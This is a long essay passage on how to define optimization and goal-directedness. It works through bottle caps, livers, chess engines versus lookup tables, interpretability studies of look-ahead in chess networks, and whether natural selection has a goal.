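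Filan nevertheless considers the cap the weaker of two counterexamples, because the extra condition rules it out as an optimizer. "A rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description of the cap than any account of what it optimizes. Filan isn't entirely comfortable with this answer, since a badly flawed optimizer may also be easy to predict from its source code, and it should surely still count as an optimizer.

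The other counterexample is Filan's liver. If it were missing or behaved very differently, Filan would be dead and have much less money in the bank. Given how the rest of the body works, it is also hard to think of anything the liver could do to make him much richer. By the difference-making definition, then, the liver is an excellent optimizer of Filan's bank balance. But the liver breaks down toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals needed for digestion. If it has a goal at all, it is something like doing those things, so the definition makes a wrong-goal error.

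A preference for simple descriptions doesn't obviously help here, because the liver is complicated and "it keeps the bank balance up" is much shorter than a list of what it does. Filan even thinks the biochemical description is the less precise of the two. This puzzled one reader, with some reason, since nobody could work out from the goal of a high bank balance that the liver makes bile without a detailed description of the rest of the body. A simplicity rule might still exclude this goal if it counted the length of that description too, but then we would have to specify which background knowledge to leave out of the count.

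### Repairs to the definition

Readers of Filan's post suggested several repairs. One pointed out that the cap and the liver both come from optimizers with relevant aims, an engineer and (more loosely) evolution, and suggested that the definition might pick out things downstream from an optimizer. Filan replied that the earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, because there would be far fewer of them without it. The reader added that the optimizer must have helped cause the thing, which excludes the crust because it is much older than the hotel chain. This condition may not exclude the liver, though, because if you give up drinking to keep your job, your wish for an income helps cause your healthy liver.

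This repair also can't define "optimizer", since it uses the word. It is more useful as a reminder that being made for something is different from pursuing it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), whose definition of an optimizer requires an internal search, uses the bottle cap to make this point. The cap's purpose is what its designer optimized it to do, but it has no goal because it doesn't optimize for anything itself.

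Another reader suggested looking at how the effect comes about. The liver affects the bank balance only through its owner's health, so we should call it a health optimizer. But by the same reasoning, we would have to describe every system by its most immediate effects. Your brain affects your bank balance only by moving your muscles, but moving muscles isn't your goal. The reader proposed choosing the goal that best summarizes what the system does. For the brain of someone who works for money, that goal is money, and for the liver it is health. The best summary may depend on who is asking, since a doctor may find "detoxifies the blood" as simple as other people find "keeps you healthy".

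We can reach the same result with less dependence on the observer by breaking the link between health and money. If your employer goes bankrupt, you will probably look for another job, but your liver will function as before. The same is true if you take a vow of poverty and give everything away.

The third suggestion was that a genuine optimizer may be one that succeeds in a wide range of environments, including hostile ones. We probably couldn't remove a superintelligent bottle cap that was dedicated to staying on its bottle and had manufacturing arms, whereas an ordinary cap stays on in far fewer circumstances. But someone else asked how to count environments, since boulders do better than people at many tasks in most realistic circumstances, such as staying on a hillside through storms and hard winters. Hostile environments are a better test because a determined person, unlike a boulder,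 will walk back up the hill after we carry them off it, but we still need to decide how much weight to give those environments.

The most promising suggestion was that an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two ways of affecting it, and connect what it senses to what it does so that some quantity tends to increase. This criterion handles both of Filan's cases. The bottle cap senses nothing and can do only one thing. The liver responds to the blood but not to the bank balance, so it doesn't count as optimizing the bank balance. The criterion is close to requiring a separate error signal, a requirement that also excludes the marble.

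Some cases remain borderline. A bubble in boiling water moves towards lower pressure, and whether it qualifies depends on whether we think it had the option of going elsewhere. The reader accepted that ambiguity. It is less clear how closely a system has to track its goal. Blood is a very poor proxy for a bank balance, as the reader said, but most goal pursuit relies on proxies. A thermostat registers only the temperature of its own sensor, and people who have seen their retirement savings only as numbers on a screen are still saving for retirement.

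### Flint's answers

Flint's definition excludes the cap for a different reason. It requires a system to move from a large basin of attraction to a small target set. *The ground of optimization* treats the bottle, the cap and the water as one system, whose target set contains every arrangement in which the water is inside the bottle. The basin contains the same arrangements, so the system only stays in the target set, just as a rock's molecules stay together. If we put one water molecule outside the bottle, the cap won't bring it back.

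A reader objected that water in a bottle cap evaporates, so the cap tends to end up dry from many starting states. The reader added that Flint couldn't dismiss this as a mere increase in entropy, because people and robots also increase the entropy around them when they work. Flint answered that the example was about a cap on a bottle, but agreed that a container built to evaporate water and condense it in the middle would be an optimizing system. Such a container, like the ball in the valley, would have nothing resembling agency.

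An ordinary capped bottle works as well as this special container. If we shake it, the water runs back to the lowest part. If the target is "water in the lowest part", the target set is smaller than the basin, so the capped bottle is a weak optimizing system. The cap makes it more robust, since we can turn the bottle upside down without spilling the water. Flint's verdict is correct for the target that Filan had in mind, but it doesn't show that the bottle fails the definition for every target.

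Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is the part that does the optimizing. A person working to make money, together with the economy, is an optimizing system that tends towards a high bank balance, and the liver is a necessary part of that system. Asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is the part that moves a car.

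This is fair for trees and planets, but we can't always avoid the question. Flint agrees that when a robot moves a ball around a valley, the robot is the engine. Filan's engineers need to know whether their controller is optimizing, and telling them that the controller and the world together are optimizing won't help them much.

*Optimizer*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, proposes a way to find the part of a system responsible for optimization. If two states of the system differ only in one region, and only one of them leads to optimization, this is good evidence that the region is responsible. But this brings back the difference-making definition, which the liver satisfies, because a person whose liver fails stops making money. It would be better to ask whether changing a region can redirect the optimization as well as stop it. Some changes to your brain would make you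 work towards something other than money, whereas changes to your liver would mostly just make you ill.

### A champion behind the chair

The cap and the liver affect a result without pursuing it. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that a system can also pursue a result without affecting whether it happens. The idea comes from a type of thought experiment named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In one example, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. She doesn't know that a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided not to. She couldn't have avoided shooting Bob, but she still seems responsible because the chip never did anything.

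In Filan's version, a fairly good Go player imagines what would happen after various moves and plays the ones that make winning more likely. Unknown to the player, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind them, ready to take over if they play very badly or disappear. If the player has a 70% chance of winning and Shin would have a 99% chance, removing the player raises their side's chances by 29 percentage points, so the difference-making definition implies that the player is optimizing to lose. If the substitute were exactly as good as the player, removing the player would not change the chance of winning, and the definition would imply that the player wasn't trying to win.

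One commenter wasn't sure that this succeeds. If you truly wanted your side to win, it would be a mistake not to let Shin play, so perhaps your goal is to win by yourself or to have fun. That may well be true of players who know that Shin is there, but the commenter admitted that it is harder to account for a player who doesn't know, and gave a more extreme example. A woman has spent her life in a room with a button, and people outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates nice paintings. She likes paintings, so she presses it regularly. The button actually destroys paintings, so if we judge her goal by the effects of her actions, it is to destroy them.

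The natural fix is to average over all the situations a system might be in, given its evidence. Very few Go players have a champion behind their chair, so removing the player makes a win less likely on average. Likewise, someone with such good evidence about a button is usually right about what it does. But we have to choose whose probabilities to use. If we use our own for every agent, agents with different expectations will look silly to us. If we use the agent's, we first have to find out how it represents the world. Either way, averaging doesn't rule out the original counterexamples, because caps keep water in bottles and livers keep people alive to earn money in nearly every situation.

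Filan thinks that Flint's definition handles the Go case well, at least if the opponent is weaker than the player. The room as a whole does tend towards a win, but it would do so even if the player fell asleep, because Shin would take over. So Flint's definition is correct about the room but doesn't determine whether the player is trying to win.

### Is there a better definition now?

When Filan later reviewed the 2018 post, it still seemed right but hadn't started the conversation Filan had hoped for. Its main contribution was to ask for a definition that avoids the counterexamples, ideally one based on how a system works. As far as Filan knew, nobody had developed one.

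In the post, Filan counts gradient ascent as optimization because we can see from the algorithm that each step improves its objective a bit. A reader suggested making this a criterion, so that an optimizer must have a step that provably increases the objective. We could check this criterion from the code, but it would exclude the program for finding the square root of 2, which moves away from the answer if its first guess is too large.

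Code can also be misleading. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Filan asked Evan Hubinger about a maze program with a variable called "my_utility" and a function called "my_maximizer". The variable stands for the length of the path, and a bad programmer has set the function to minimize it. Someone who saw only the names would expect the program to look for the longest path, but it finds the shortest. Hubinger answered that the program's real objective is the negative of the one in the code. He said that we need tools that show what a program is actually doing, and that researchers couldn't yet look inside trained models and tell whether they were searching.

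Researchers have since made progress with small networks. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a network that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban plans its moves. It identifies where the network represents its path, and something like a learned measure of how good each action is. This measure ignores the plan's length, a harmless difference from the training reward, which deducted 0.1 for every step. Language models have been harder to study. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found internal states that fit its agent's behaviour, but changing them didn't reliably change what the agent did. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for an internal state that lasts while a model pursues a goal and disappears once the model achieves the goal or recognizes that it is impossible.

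Filan's complaint about definitions still holds, because methods that find planning in one network don't define optimization for every system. *Defining optimization*, also on Dovetail's wiki, says there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system and lists the bottle cap as a difficult case. In the forum thread *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, someone asked whether there is an accepted threshold. The reply called this still "kind of an open research question" and linked to the posts by Filan and Flint.

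## Does a lookup table that plays chess want to win?

A chess engine is goal-directed under nearly every definition of the term. The exceptions are theories that reserve goals for living things. A classical engine works by minimax search. It lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It then scores the final positions and picks the move that guarantees the best score if the opponent always makes the most damaging reply.

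As with AlphaGo, we usually can't predict an engine's next move, but we can predict that it will win. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better player than a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. An amateur guessing either player's next move can only pick what looks best to an amateur, so the guesses will be the same for both. Someone who holds this belief can predict only that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won.

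Ratings can quantify this kind of prediction. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives the April 2026 ratings of two leading engines as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, which relies more heavily on neural networks. By the standard rating formula, a player rated d points higher than the opponent should take 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points, so we can predict that Stockfish should take about 77% in a match against Leela without knowing how either engine moves.

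### A table of every position

Suppose that an engine always makes the same move in the same position. We run it on every legal position, write each move into a table, and delete the engine. A very simple program now plays by finding the current position in the table and making the move listed there. This gives us an argument against behavioural definitions:

1. The engine has the goal of winning.
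2. The table doesn't, because it only supplies stored moves.
3. The engine and the table would make the same move in every position.
4. A behavioural definition considers only what a system does or would do, so it must give the same verdict on two systems that would always do the same thing.

If all four premises are true, every behavioural definition gets one of the two cases wrong.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) makes a similar argument against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour, and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. They might judge this by what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with it and types the second sentence. When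 the judge answers, it finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences, and so on. The machine converses as well as Aunt Bertha, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He would still accept that Martians who think quite differently from us are intelligent, as long as they don't work like the list.

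In another of Block's examples, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move in the other game, copies the second grandmaster's reply in the first game, and so on. The grandmasters are playing each other, so Jones will score exactly one point out of two whatever happens, though he appears to be a genius. Each move he plays is a grandmaster's serious attempt to win, not his own.

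### Could anyone build it?

An obvious reply is that the chess table is impossibly large. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44*, John Tromp explains how he estimated the number in 2021. He drew two million positions at random and, with other people's help, worked out for each one whether a real game could lead to it. If we number the positions, the table needs to store only the moves. In the notation that chess programs use, there are 1,968 possible moves, so 11 bits are enough to identify one, and the table takes

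4.8 × 10^44 × 11 ≈ 5.3 × 10^45 bits.

If each carbon atom could store one bit, the table would weigh about 10^20 kilograms, or 1/700 as much as the Moon. On a rough estimate that Block considers, his list of conversations would contain 10^1500 entries, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is a good answer to anyone who offers a definition as an analysis of a concept. But many definitions in AI research only have to work for systems that someone might build, and for those definitions the size of the table matters. A machine of ordinary size that plays well in most of 10^44 chess positions has no room to store its moves, so it must work them out in some way.

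Appealing to the table's size doesn't work for small games, however. Only 5,478 positions can arise in tic-tac-toe, so a complete table fits in a few kilobytes. Chess programs also use tables for endgames with up to seven pieces. Suppose an engine searches until seven pieces are left and then looks up its moves. It would be strange to say that it stops trying to win when it starts to play perfectly. A defender of premise 2 can answer that this engine still contains a search that it would use in other positions, whereas the full table contains no search.

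Another option is to make size part of the definition. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step multiplies the work. We could define intelligence as replying sensibly without such an explosion. Block points out that this definition restricts what happens inside the system, so it is no longer behavioural. The word "avert" is also ambiguous. A cleverly compressed table might qualify if it means postponing the explosion for long enough, while human brains might not qualify if it means avoiding the explosion altogether.

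Block also imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and so does whatever you would do. He thinks this computer isn't intelligent either, even though it involves no combinatorial explosion. That conclusion is much less convincing than his verdict on the list, because a simulation that accurate would reproduce everything your brain does when you think about a move.

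### The goal behind the table

Another reply is that whatever built the table was pursuing a goal. In the comments on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, a reader suggested that creating, or even just specifying, a table that plays tic-tac-toe involves goal-directed behaviour. Shah agreed that some goal picks out the table's behaviour from everything it might have done, but added that this goal need not be inside the AI system. The reply fits the chess table well, since the engine's search produced each entry. The table would then resemble the bottle cap, which serves its designer's goal and has none of its own.

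This seems to imply that no designed machine has goals of its own. Block answers a similar objection about intelligence. If engineers give a machine general ways to learn and solve problems, it works out its own answers, but if the list of conversations produces a clever pun, a programmer already thought of that pun. By the same test, Stockfish's programmers haven't thought of the moves it will make tomorrow, but the engine has already chosen every move the table will make.

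The reply explains why the table plays so well, but it supports premise 2 and doesn't help defend behavioural definitions, because a system's origin isn't part of its behaviour. It is also hard to apply to a case Block mentions, in which the list comes into existence by chance. A chess table that arose this way would play just as well, and there would be no builder to have the goal.

Behaviourists can instead reject premise 2 and say that the table wants to win. They can point out that "it plays to win" predicts the table's results and is much shorter than its 5.3 × 10^45 bits of moves. This is the useful thing to know for someone about to play against the table.

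*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine shows it to be unintelligent, and that its internal processes are irrelevant. The corresponding reply for chess is to reject premise 3 and look for a situation in which the engine and the table would act differently.

### Search on the inside

A mechanistic definition distinguishes the engine from the table. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or policies, for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The engine qualifies because it searches through lines of play and its code contains the scoring rule. The table doesn't qualify because it contains moves without scores, and neither does the bottle cap, which doesn't search. By this definition, the table has the purpose of winning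 and the cap that of keeping water in the bottle, but neither has a goal.

The definition should require the system to compare actions it could take. If any kind of search were enough, the table would count as an optimizer with the goal of finding matching entries, because the program reading it looks through the entries for one that matches the position. But if we number the positions, the program can go straight to the right entry, and it would be odd if having a goal depended on how someone had arranged the table.

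Hubinger and colleagues admit that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent pursuit of an objective. Shah's program that picks actions beginning with the letter A suggests that search isn't sufficient. The program searches through its actions and has an explicit objective, which is 1 for actions whose names start with A and 0 for the rest. It therefore satisfies the definition, although it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

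The repair mentioned earlier requires that a goal not depend on how someone represents the options. The reader who proposed it gave a second example, a program that searches for a policy using a random objective, stops as soon as a certain string appears in its memory, and outputs whichever policy it is considering at that moment. This program's choice also depends on an arbitrary detail of its code.

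An objective should have to score results as well as pass the test of relabelling. Chess programs write a move as its starting square followed by its destination, as in "e2e4", so the moves that begin with "a" are those of pieces in White's leftmost column. A program that picks moves by this letter plays just like one that moves pieces from this column, until someone relabels the columns. The second program passes the test of relabelling, but it still has no goal in any interesting sense, because it doesn't evaluate where its moves lead. A program that looked ahead for ways to empty the column would have a goal, though an odd one.

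### Strong play without search

Goal-directedness may not require search. People often pursue goals without any obvious search, and AlphaGo's policy network seems to play to win even though it suggests moves directly from the position.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks with up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning after each legal move in a chess position. The training data contained 15.3 billion of these estimates, from about 530 million positions in human games. To choose a move, the program uses the largest network to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, without looking any further ahead, and plays the move with the highest estimate. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans online, which is grandmaster level. The table below gives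 ratings from a separate tournament between programs, which aren't comparable with ratings against humans.

| Player | Searches ahead? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's policy network alone | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero with search | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela's policy network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
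| Stockfish 16, about 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2935 | 100% |

Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the largest network's training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers and isn't a lookup table.

The program may still search in the sense that Hubinger and colleagues have in mind. It compares all its possible outputs and picks the one with the highest score, which is a search, even if it is only one move deep. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks that name a move directly, with no visible comparison. If we apply the internal-search definition literally, the first kind of network is part of an optimizer and the second may not be, although both learned chess from Stockfish. This difference in output seems unlikely to determine whether a player has a goal.

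When several moves all have an estimated chance of winning near 100%, nothing makes the first kind choose the quickest win. It may pass up a mate in three for a mate in five, then switch to a third plan, and occasionally end up with a draw. Its behaviour fits the goal of having a winning position slightly better than the goal of winning. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

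### Do chess networks look ahead?

A network might also have learned to search within a single calculation. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for this in Leela's policy network in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, so researchers can see which squares matter at each layer. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

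To test this, Jenner and colleagues changed a detail of each position, for example by removing a piece, and ran the network on the altered version. They then copied the numbers for one square from this run into a run on the original position. Copying the numbers for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) in one of the later layers reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, the next most influential square had an average effect of only 0.55.

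They also found a connection that carries information from the square of the third move back to that of the first. Setting this connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million like it, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple program to read the third move from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92% of the time.

This is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. A search must also compare alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the same network considers several lines of play and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

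In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised autumn 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek worked out which move Leela's network would make if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the network ranks the correct move first at a middle layer but no longer does by the last layer. They collected 8,648 such puzzles and repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on them. Look-ahead was working much as usual, but in 68% of these puzzles the network's final choice was a quiet move, when the solution was usually a check or a capture.

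Sandmann and colleagues then adjusted the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They also ruled out that training had taught the network to play the quiet moves, because Leela's policy network learns to imitate the results of a search, and on these puzzles that search would have put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move.

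A human player who sees a winning sacrifice but loses the nerve to make it still wants to win, so these failures don't show that the network lacks the goal. They do show that the internal-search definition is incomplete. A program could search for the best chess move, write it in a log file, and then move at random. It would be searching with an explicit objective, but its play wouldn't be aimed at winning. A mechanistic definition should also require the search result to control what the system does. In Leela's network, the result of looking ahead only partly controls the move.

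### Changing the rules

Shah's two tic-tac-toe programs play alike until someone reverses the rules. A chess engine and a lookup table seem to differ in the same way. If we reverse the sign of the engine's score, it will play to lose as skillfully as it played to win. The table has no score to reverse, so we would have to replace its moves one by one to get the same result.

However, the engine didn't adapt by itself, since we edited its objective. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, had this problem with Horde, a chess variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing every white piece. Stockfish is built to pursue checkmate and can't play Horde, so they had to use a modified version called Fairy-Stockfish.

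Their own network had learned only to copy Stockfish's moves in ordinary chess, yet it could play Horde after a fashion. About 96% of its moves were legal. Against five weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish, it won 31 of 250 games as White and, going by the table of results, 45 of 250 as Black. (The text gives 76 wins as Black, which seems to be the total for both colours.)

On a crude generalization test, then, a network that copies moves would score higher than the strongest engine in the world. But capturing pieces is usually a good idea in ordinary chess too, so the network's old way of playing partly suited the new aim. Even so, it came last of the six players in its Horde tournament. Mészáros and colleagues also shuffled the pieces in the starting position without changing the aim. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came fifth of six here, compared with third in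 ordinary chess. A useful test should change the aim so that the old behaviour becomes wrong.

### Habits and goals

Psychologists have a test like this for animals. They distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. An animal performs a goal-directed action because it expects a result it currently wants, while a familiar situation triggers a habit whether or not the animal still wants the result. If you move house and then drive to your old address after work, you are acting out of habit.

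Habits and goal-directed actions look the same until the result loses its value, so experimenters use a method called outcome devaluation to tell them apart. In a classic experiment from the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Away from the lever, they then made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets, so that these rats came to avoid them. When they returned the rats to the lever, it no longer delivered anything, so the rats couldn't learn during the test that pressing led to something unpleasant. To press less, a rat had to combine its knowledge that pressing brings pellets with its new dislike of pellets.

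The rats that had become ill pressed less, so their pressing was goal-directed. Adams later found that after much longer training, in which rats earned 500 pellets instead of 100, those that had become ill pressed about as much as those that still liked the pellets.

Machine learning has a similar distinction between model-based and model-free systems. A model-based system predicts the results of its actions, so it can change its behavior as soon as a result loses its value. A model-free system stores only how well each action has worked, and typically needs new experience before its behavior changes.

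Running this test on chess programs requires a signal that checkmate has lost its value. Suppose a screen beside the board shows either "win" or "lose", and the engine reverses its score whenever it reads "lose". The original table has no entries for the screen, so it keeps playing moves that lead to checkmate. Premise 3 is then false, and a behavioural definition can distinguish the two systems. But an engine that can't read the screen would also fail the test. As with the reversed tic-tac-toe rules, failure counts against having a goal only if the system could have detected the change.

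### A larger table

The table can also catch up. If we store one move for each position when the screen shows "win" and another for when it shows "lose", we have a table with 9.6 × 10^44 entries that passes the test. The same trick works for any finite test. If a system can receive k different inputs at each step and the test lasts n steps, the number of possible input histories is

k + k² + … + kⁿ.

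The number of possible histories may be enormous, but it is finite, so a table can list what the engine would do after each one. In a devaluation test, the table lists different moves for the histories in which checkmate has lost its value.

Each independent yes-or-no change to the rules doubles the table, so after fifteen changes it needs about 1.7 × 10^50 bits, more than the number of atoms in the Earth, while the engine needs only fifteen extra settings. A real machine that handles every combination of these changes therefore cannot be reading its moves from a complete table. The table also works only for changes that its builders thought of, so someone who invents a sixteenth change afterwards can still detect the table.

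We could try to exclude even imaginary tables by requiring a system to pass tests of any length. Block objects that people would fail too, because they die. One could reply that people with unlimited time and memory could go on forever, whereas any given table would eventually run out. Block accepts this, but argues that describing what people would do with unlimited memory requires distinguishing their memory from the mechanisms that use it, which a strict behaviourist can't do. Researchers who study chess programs have no reason to be so strict, since they can read the code and check whether it contains a score that they could change.

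## Does evolution have a goal?

Some of the earlier arguments used evolution as a substitute designer, but it is harder to say whether evolution itself has a goal. Natural selection happens when individuals differ, their offspring inherit the differences, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Over many generations, it produces eyes, wings and kidneys that look designed.

Evolution can also produce the same result more than once. The white-throated rail, a bird from Madagascar, colonized the island of Aldabra and lost the ability to fly. The sea later covered the island and wiped out the flightless birds. After the island re-emerged, rails from Madagascar colonized it and lost flight again. This resembles the plasticity of a falcon that can reach its prey from anywhere in a field. But nothing in the process contained a prediction or description of a flightless rail. It is also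 unclear what would be pursuing the goal. It could be the rails, the island or all life on Earth, but no single part of any of these does the selecting.

### What selection increases

*How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* (Svensson and Connallon, 2018) describes a simple model in which a new variant does well while rare and worse as it becomes common. The model casts doubt on the popular view that evolution aims at fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring an individual leaves.

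In a version with invented numbers, plants of type B leave 8 seeds each. Plants of type A leave 10 − 4p, where p is A's share of the population, perhaps because A plants compete with each other for deep water. All seeds are equally likely to survive, and each survivor grows into a plant of its parent's type. If A starts at 1%, an A plant leaves 9.96 seeds and the average plant leaves 8.02, so A's share in the next generation is 1% × 9.96 / 8.02, or about 1.24%.

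| A's share | Seeds per A plant | Seeds per B plant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.96 | 8 | 8.02 |
| 25% | 9 | 8 | 8.25 |
| 40% | 8.4 | 8 | 8.16 |
| 50% | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The average is highest when A's share is 25%. But A keeps spreading, because an A plant still leaves more seeds than a B plant. A stops spreading at 50%, where the average is the same as before A appeared.

Average fitness can also end up lower than it started. Some viruses make proteins that other viruses in the same cell can use. *Cooperative Virus-Virus Interactions* describes a model in which a cooperator loses an amount of fitness c and its partner gains a larger amount b, while a cheat gives nothing and loses nothing. Suppose that every virus has a basic fitness of 5, b is 3 and c is 1. In a population of cooperators, average fitness is 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. A cheat's fitness is 1 higher than a cooperator's whichever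 type it meets, so cheats take over, and the average drops to 5. *The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness* cites an experiment in which something similar happened to phi6, a virus that infects bacteria.

This is consistent with the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection never lowers average fitness, because the theorem assumes a constant environment, and a plant's environment includes the other plants. Svensson and Connallon show how the two fit together by splitting the rate of change in average fitness into two terms. Fisher's term is p(1 − p)(W<sub>A</sub> − W<sub>B</sub>)², where W<sub>A</sub> and W<sub>B</sub> are the fitnesses of the two types, and it can't be negative. The other term is the effect of A's spread on everyone's fitness. When A's share is 40%, Fisher's term is about 0.04 and the other is about −0.15, so average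 fitness falls.

Average fitness is a poor candidate for a goal in the long run too. In a population of stable size, individuals on average just replace themselves, however well or badly adapted they are. Selection does reliably increase the share of whichever variant currently leaves more offspring, but calling this evolution's goal says little more than that variants that spread become more common.

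### Selection and control

Yudkowsky measures a process's optimization power by how small a target it hits. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski argues that this lumps together two kinds of optimization. A selection process tries many candidates, gets feedback on each, and keeps the good ones, like a program that tests many designs and outputs the best. A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't try ten routes and keep the best, so it has to correct its course using its sensors. Its target is small only relative to the other places it might have gone, and someone has to decide which of those to count.

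A growing plant is also a controller. Demski compares it to a very complex thermostat, with no target represented in any one place. A missile may have a simple model of where its target is and calculate its steering from a formula, which gives it an explicit objective and a way of reasoning about how to achieve it. It still has no goal under the internal-search definition, because it doesn't compare alternatives. A chess engine is a controller because it can't take back its moves in a game, but it selects each one by search.

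Demski says that evolution is obviously a selection process, since it tries out a great many variants. A commenter pointed out that it fits Demski's own list of features poorly. A typical selection process can try any candidate at any time, whereas evolution can only modify what already exists. In a typical selection process, earlier choices don't affect how good a candidate is, but the success of a plant of type A depends on how many plants of that type already exist. Evolution also has no final output that would make earlier failures irrelevant. Demski had already conceded part of this, noting that evolution looks more like an "online" algorithm, in which every result along the way counts.

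Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. This seems right for evolution. We can analyse it as selection by asking which variants arose in a population and which of them spread, or as control by asking how well a lineage keeps up with a changing climate over its single history.

Calling something a selection process or a controller doesn't show that it has a goal. A sieve selects gravel by size without trying to do anything. The distinction is more useful for showing how a process can differ from what it produces. Natural selection filtered many kinds of plant, and each surviving plant is a controller that grows towards the light in a single attempt. A plant can therefore have a goal in whatever thin sense a thermostat does, even if natural selection has none.

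### What the definitions imply

The plants in the table satisfy Flint's definition of an optimizing system. If we raise A's share to 90%, each A plant leaves only 6.4 seeds, and the share falls back to 50%. By this definition, the population is optimizing for an even mixture, although the plants would leave more seeds if A stayed at 25%. As with the marble, the definition identifies where the system comes to rest. Field theory, which counts the marble as barely goal-directed, can count the rails too, because the ecology of Aldabra directs them as gravity directs the marble. But if cats arrived on the island, selection might start to favour flight. A missile also changes direction when its target moves, but it keeps getting closer to the same target, and it is hard to name anything that evolution approaches in this way.

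The internal-search definition excludes evolution if we apply it strictly. Populations go through huge numbers of genomes, but nothing represents an objective or scores the genomes by it, and their carriers either reproduce or don't. A requirement of far-sightedness excludes evolution even more clearly, since A spreads past 25% and cheats replace cooperators whatever happens to the population later.

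Imagining that parents want grandchildren is more useful for predicting sex ratios than imagining that evolution wants large populations. If evolution wanted populations to grow, we would expect far more daughters than sons in species whose males don't help raise the young, because a few males can fertilize all the females. Fisher reasoned about parents instead. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so if 10 males and 90 females have 180 young, each male averages 18 and each female averages 2. Parents who produce sons will then have many more grandchildren, and sons will become more common until the sexes are about equal in number, as they are in a great many species.

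The philosopher Samir Okasha makes a similar distinction in a 2018 book. According to Wilson's review of the book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha thinks that biologists are often justified in treating organisms as agents, but that treating selection itself as an agent often leads to confusion. Okasha also finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximizes fitness. In *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, Veit (2021) agrees that treating selection as an agent probably does more harm than good, though it may help people learn the theory. Veit notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin defends the practice.

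### Genes, organisms or neither?

Some biologists see little need for caution about treating organisms as agents. Gardner (2019) argues that people solve problems about agents with goals much better than the same problems in abstract form, so biologists who think of organisms as agents will notice more patterns and derive testable predictions more easily.

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, accepts that this can work, but only if the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its fitness. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry a variant of the X chromosome that prevents them from producing sperm with a Y chromosome. This helps the variant spread, but it leaves the fly with far fewer sperm, which does it no good. Similarly, a parasite called the liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass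 every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. A biologist who asks what the fly or the ant is trying to achieve will be misled.

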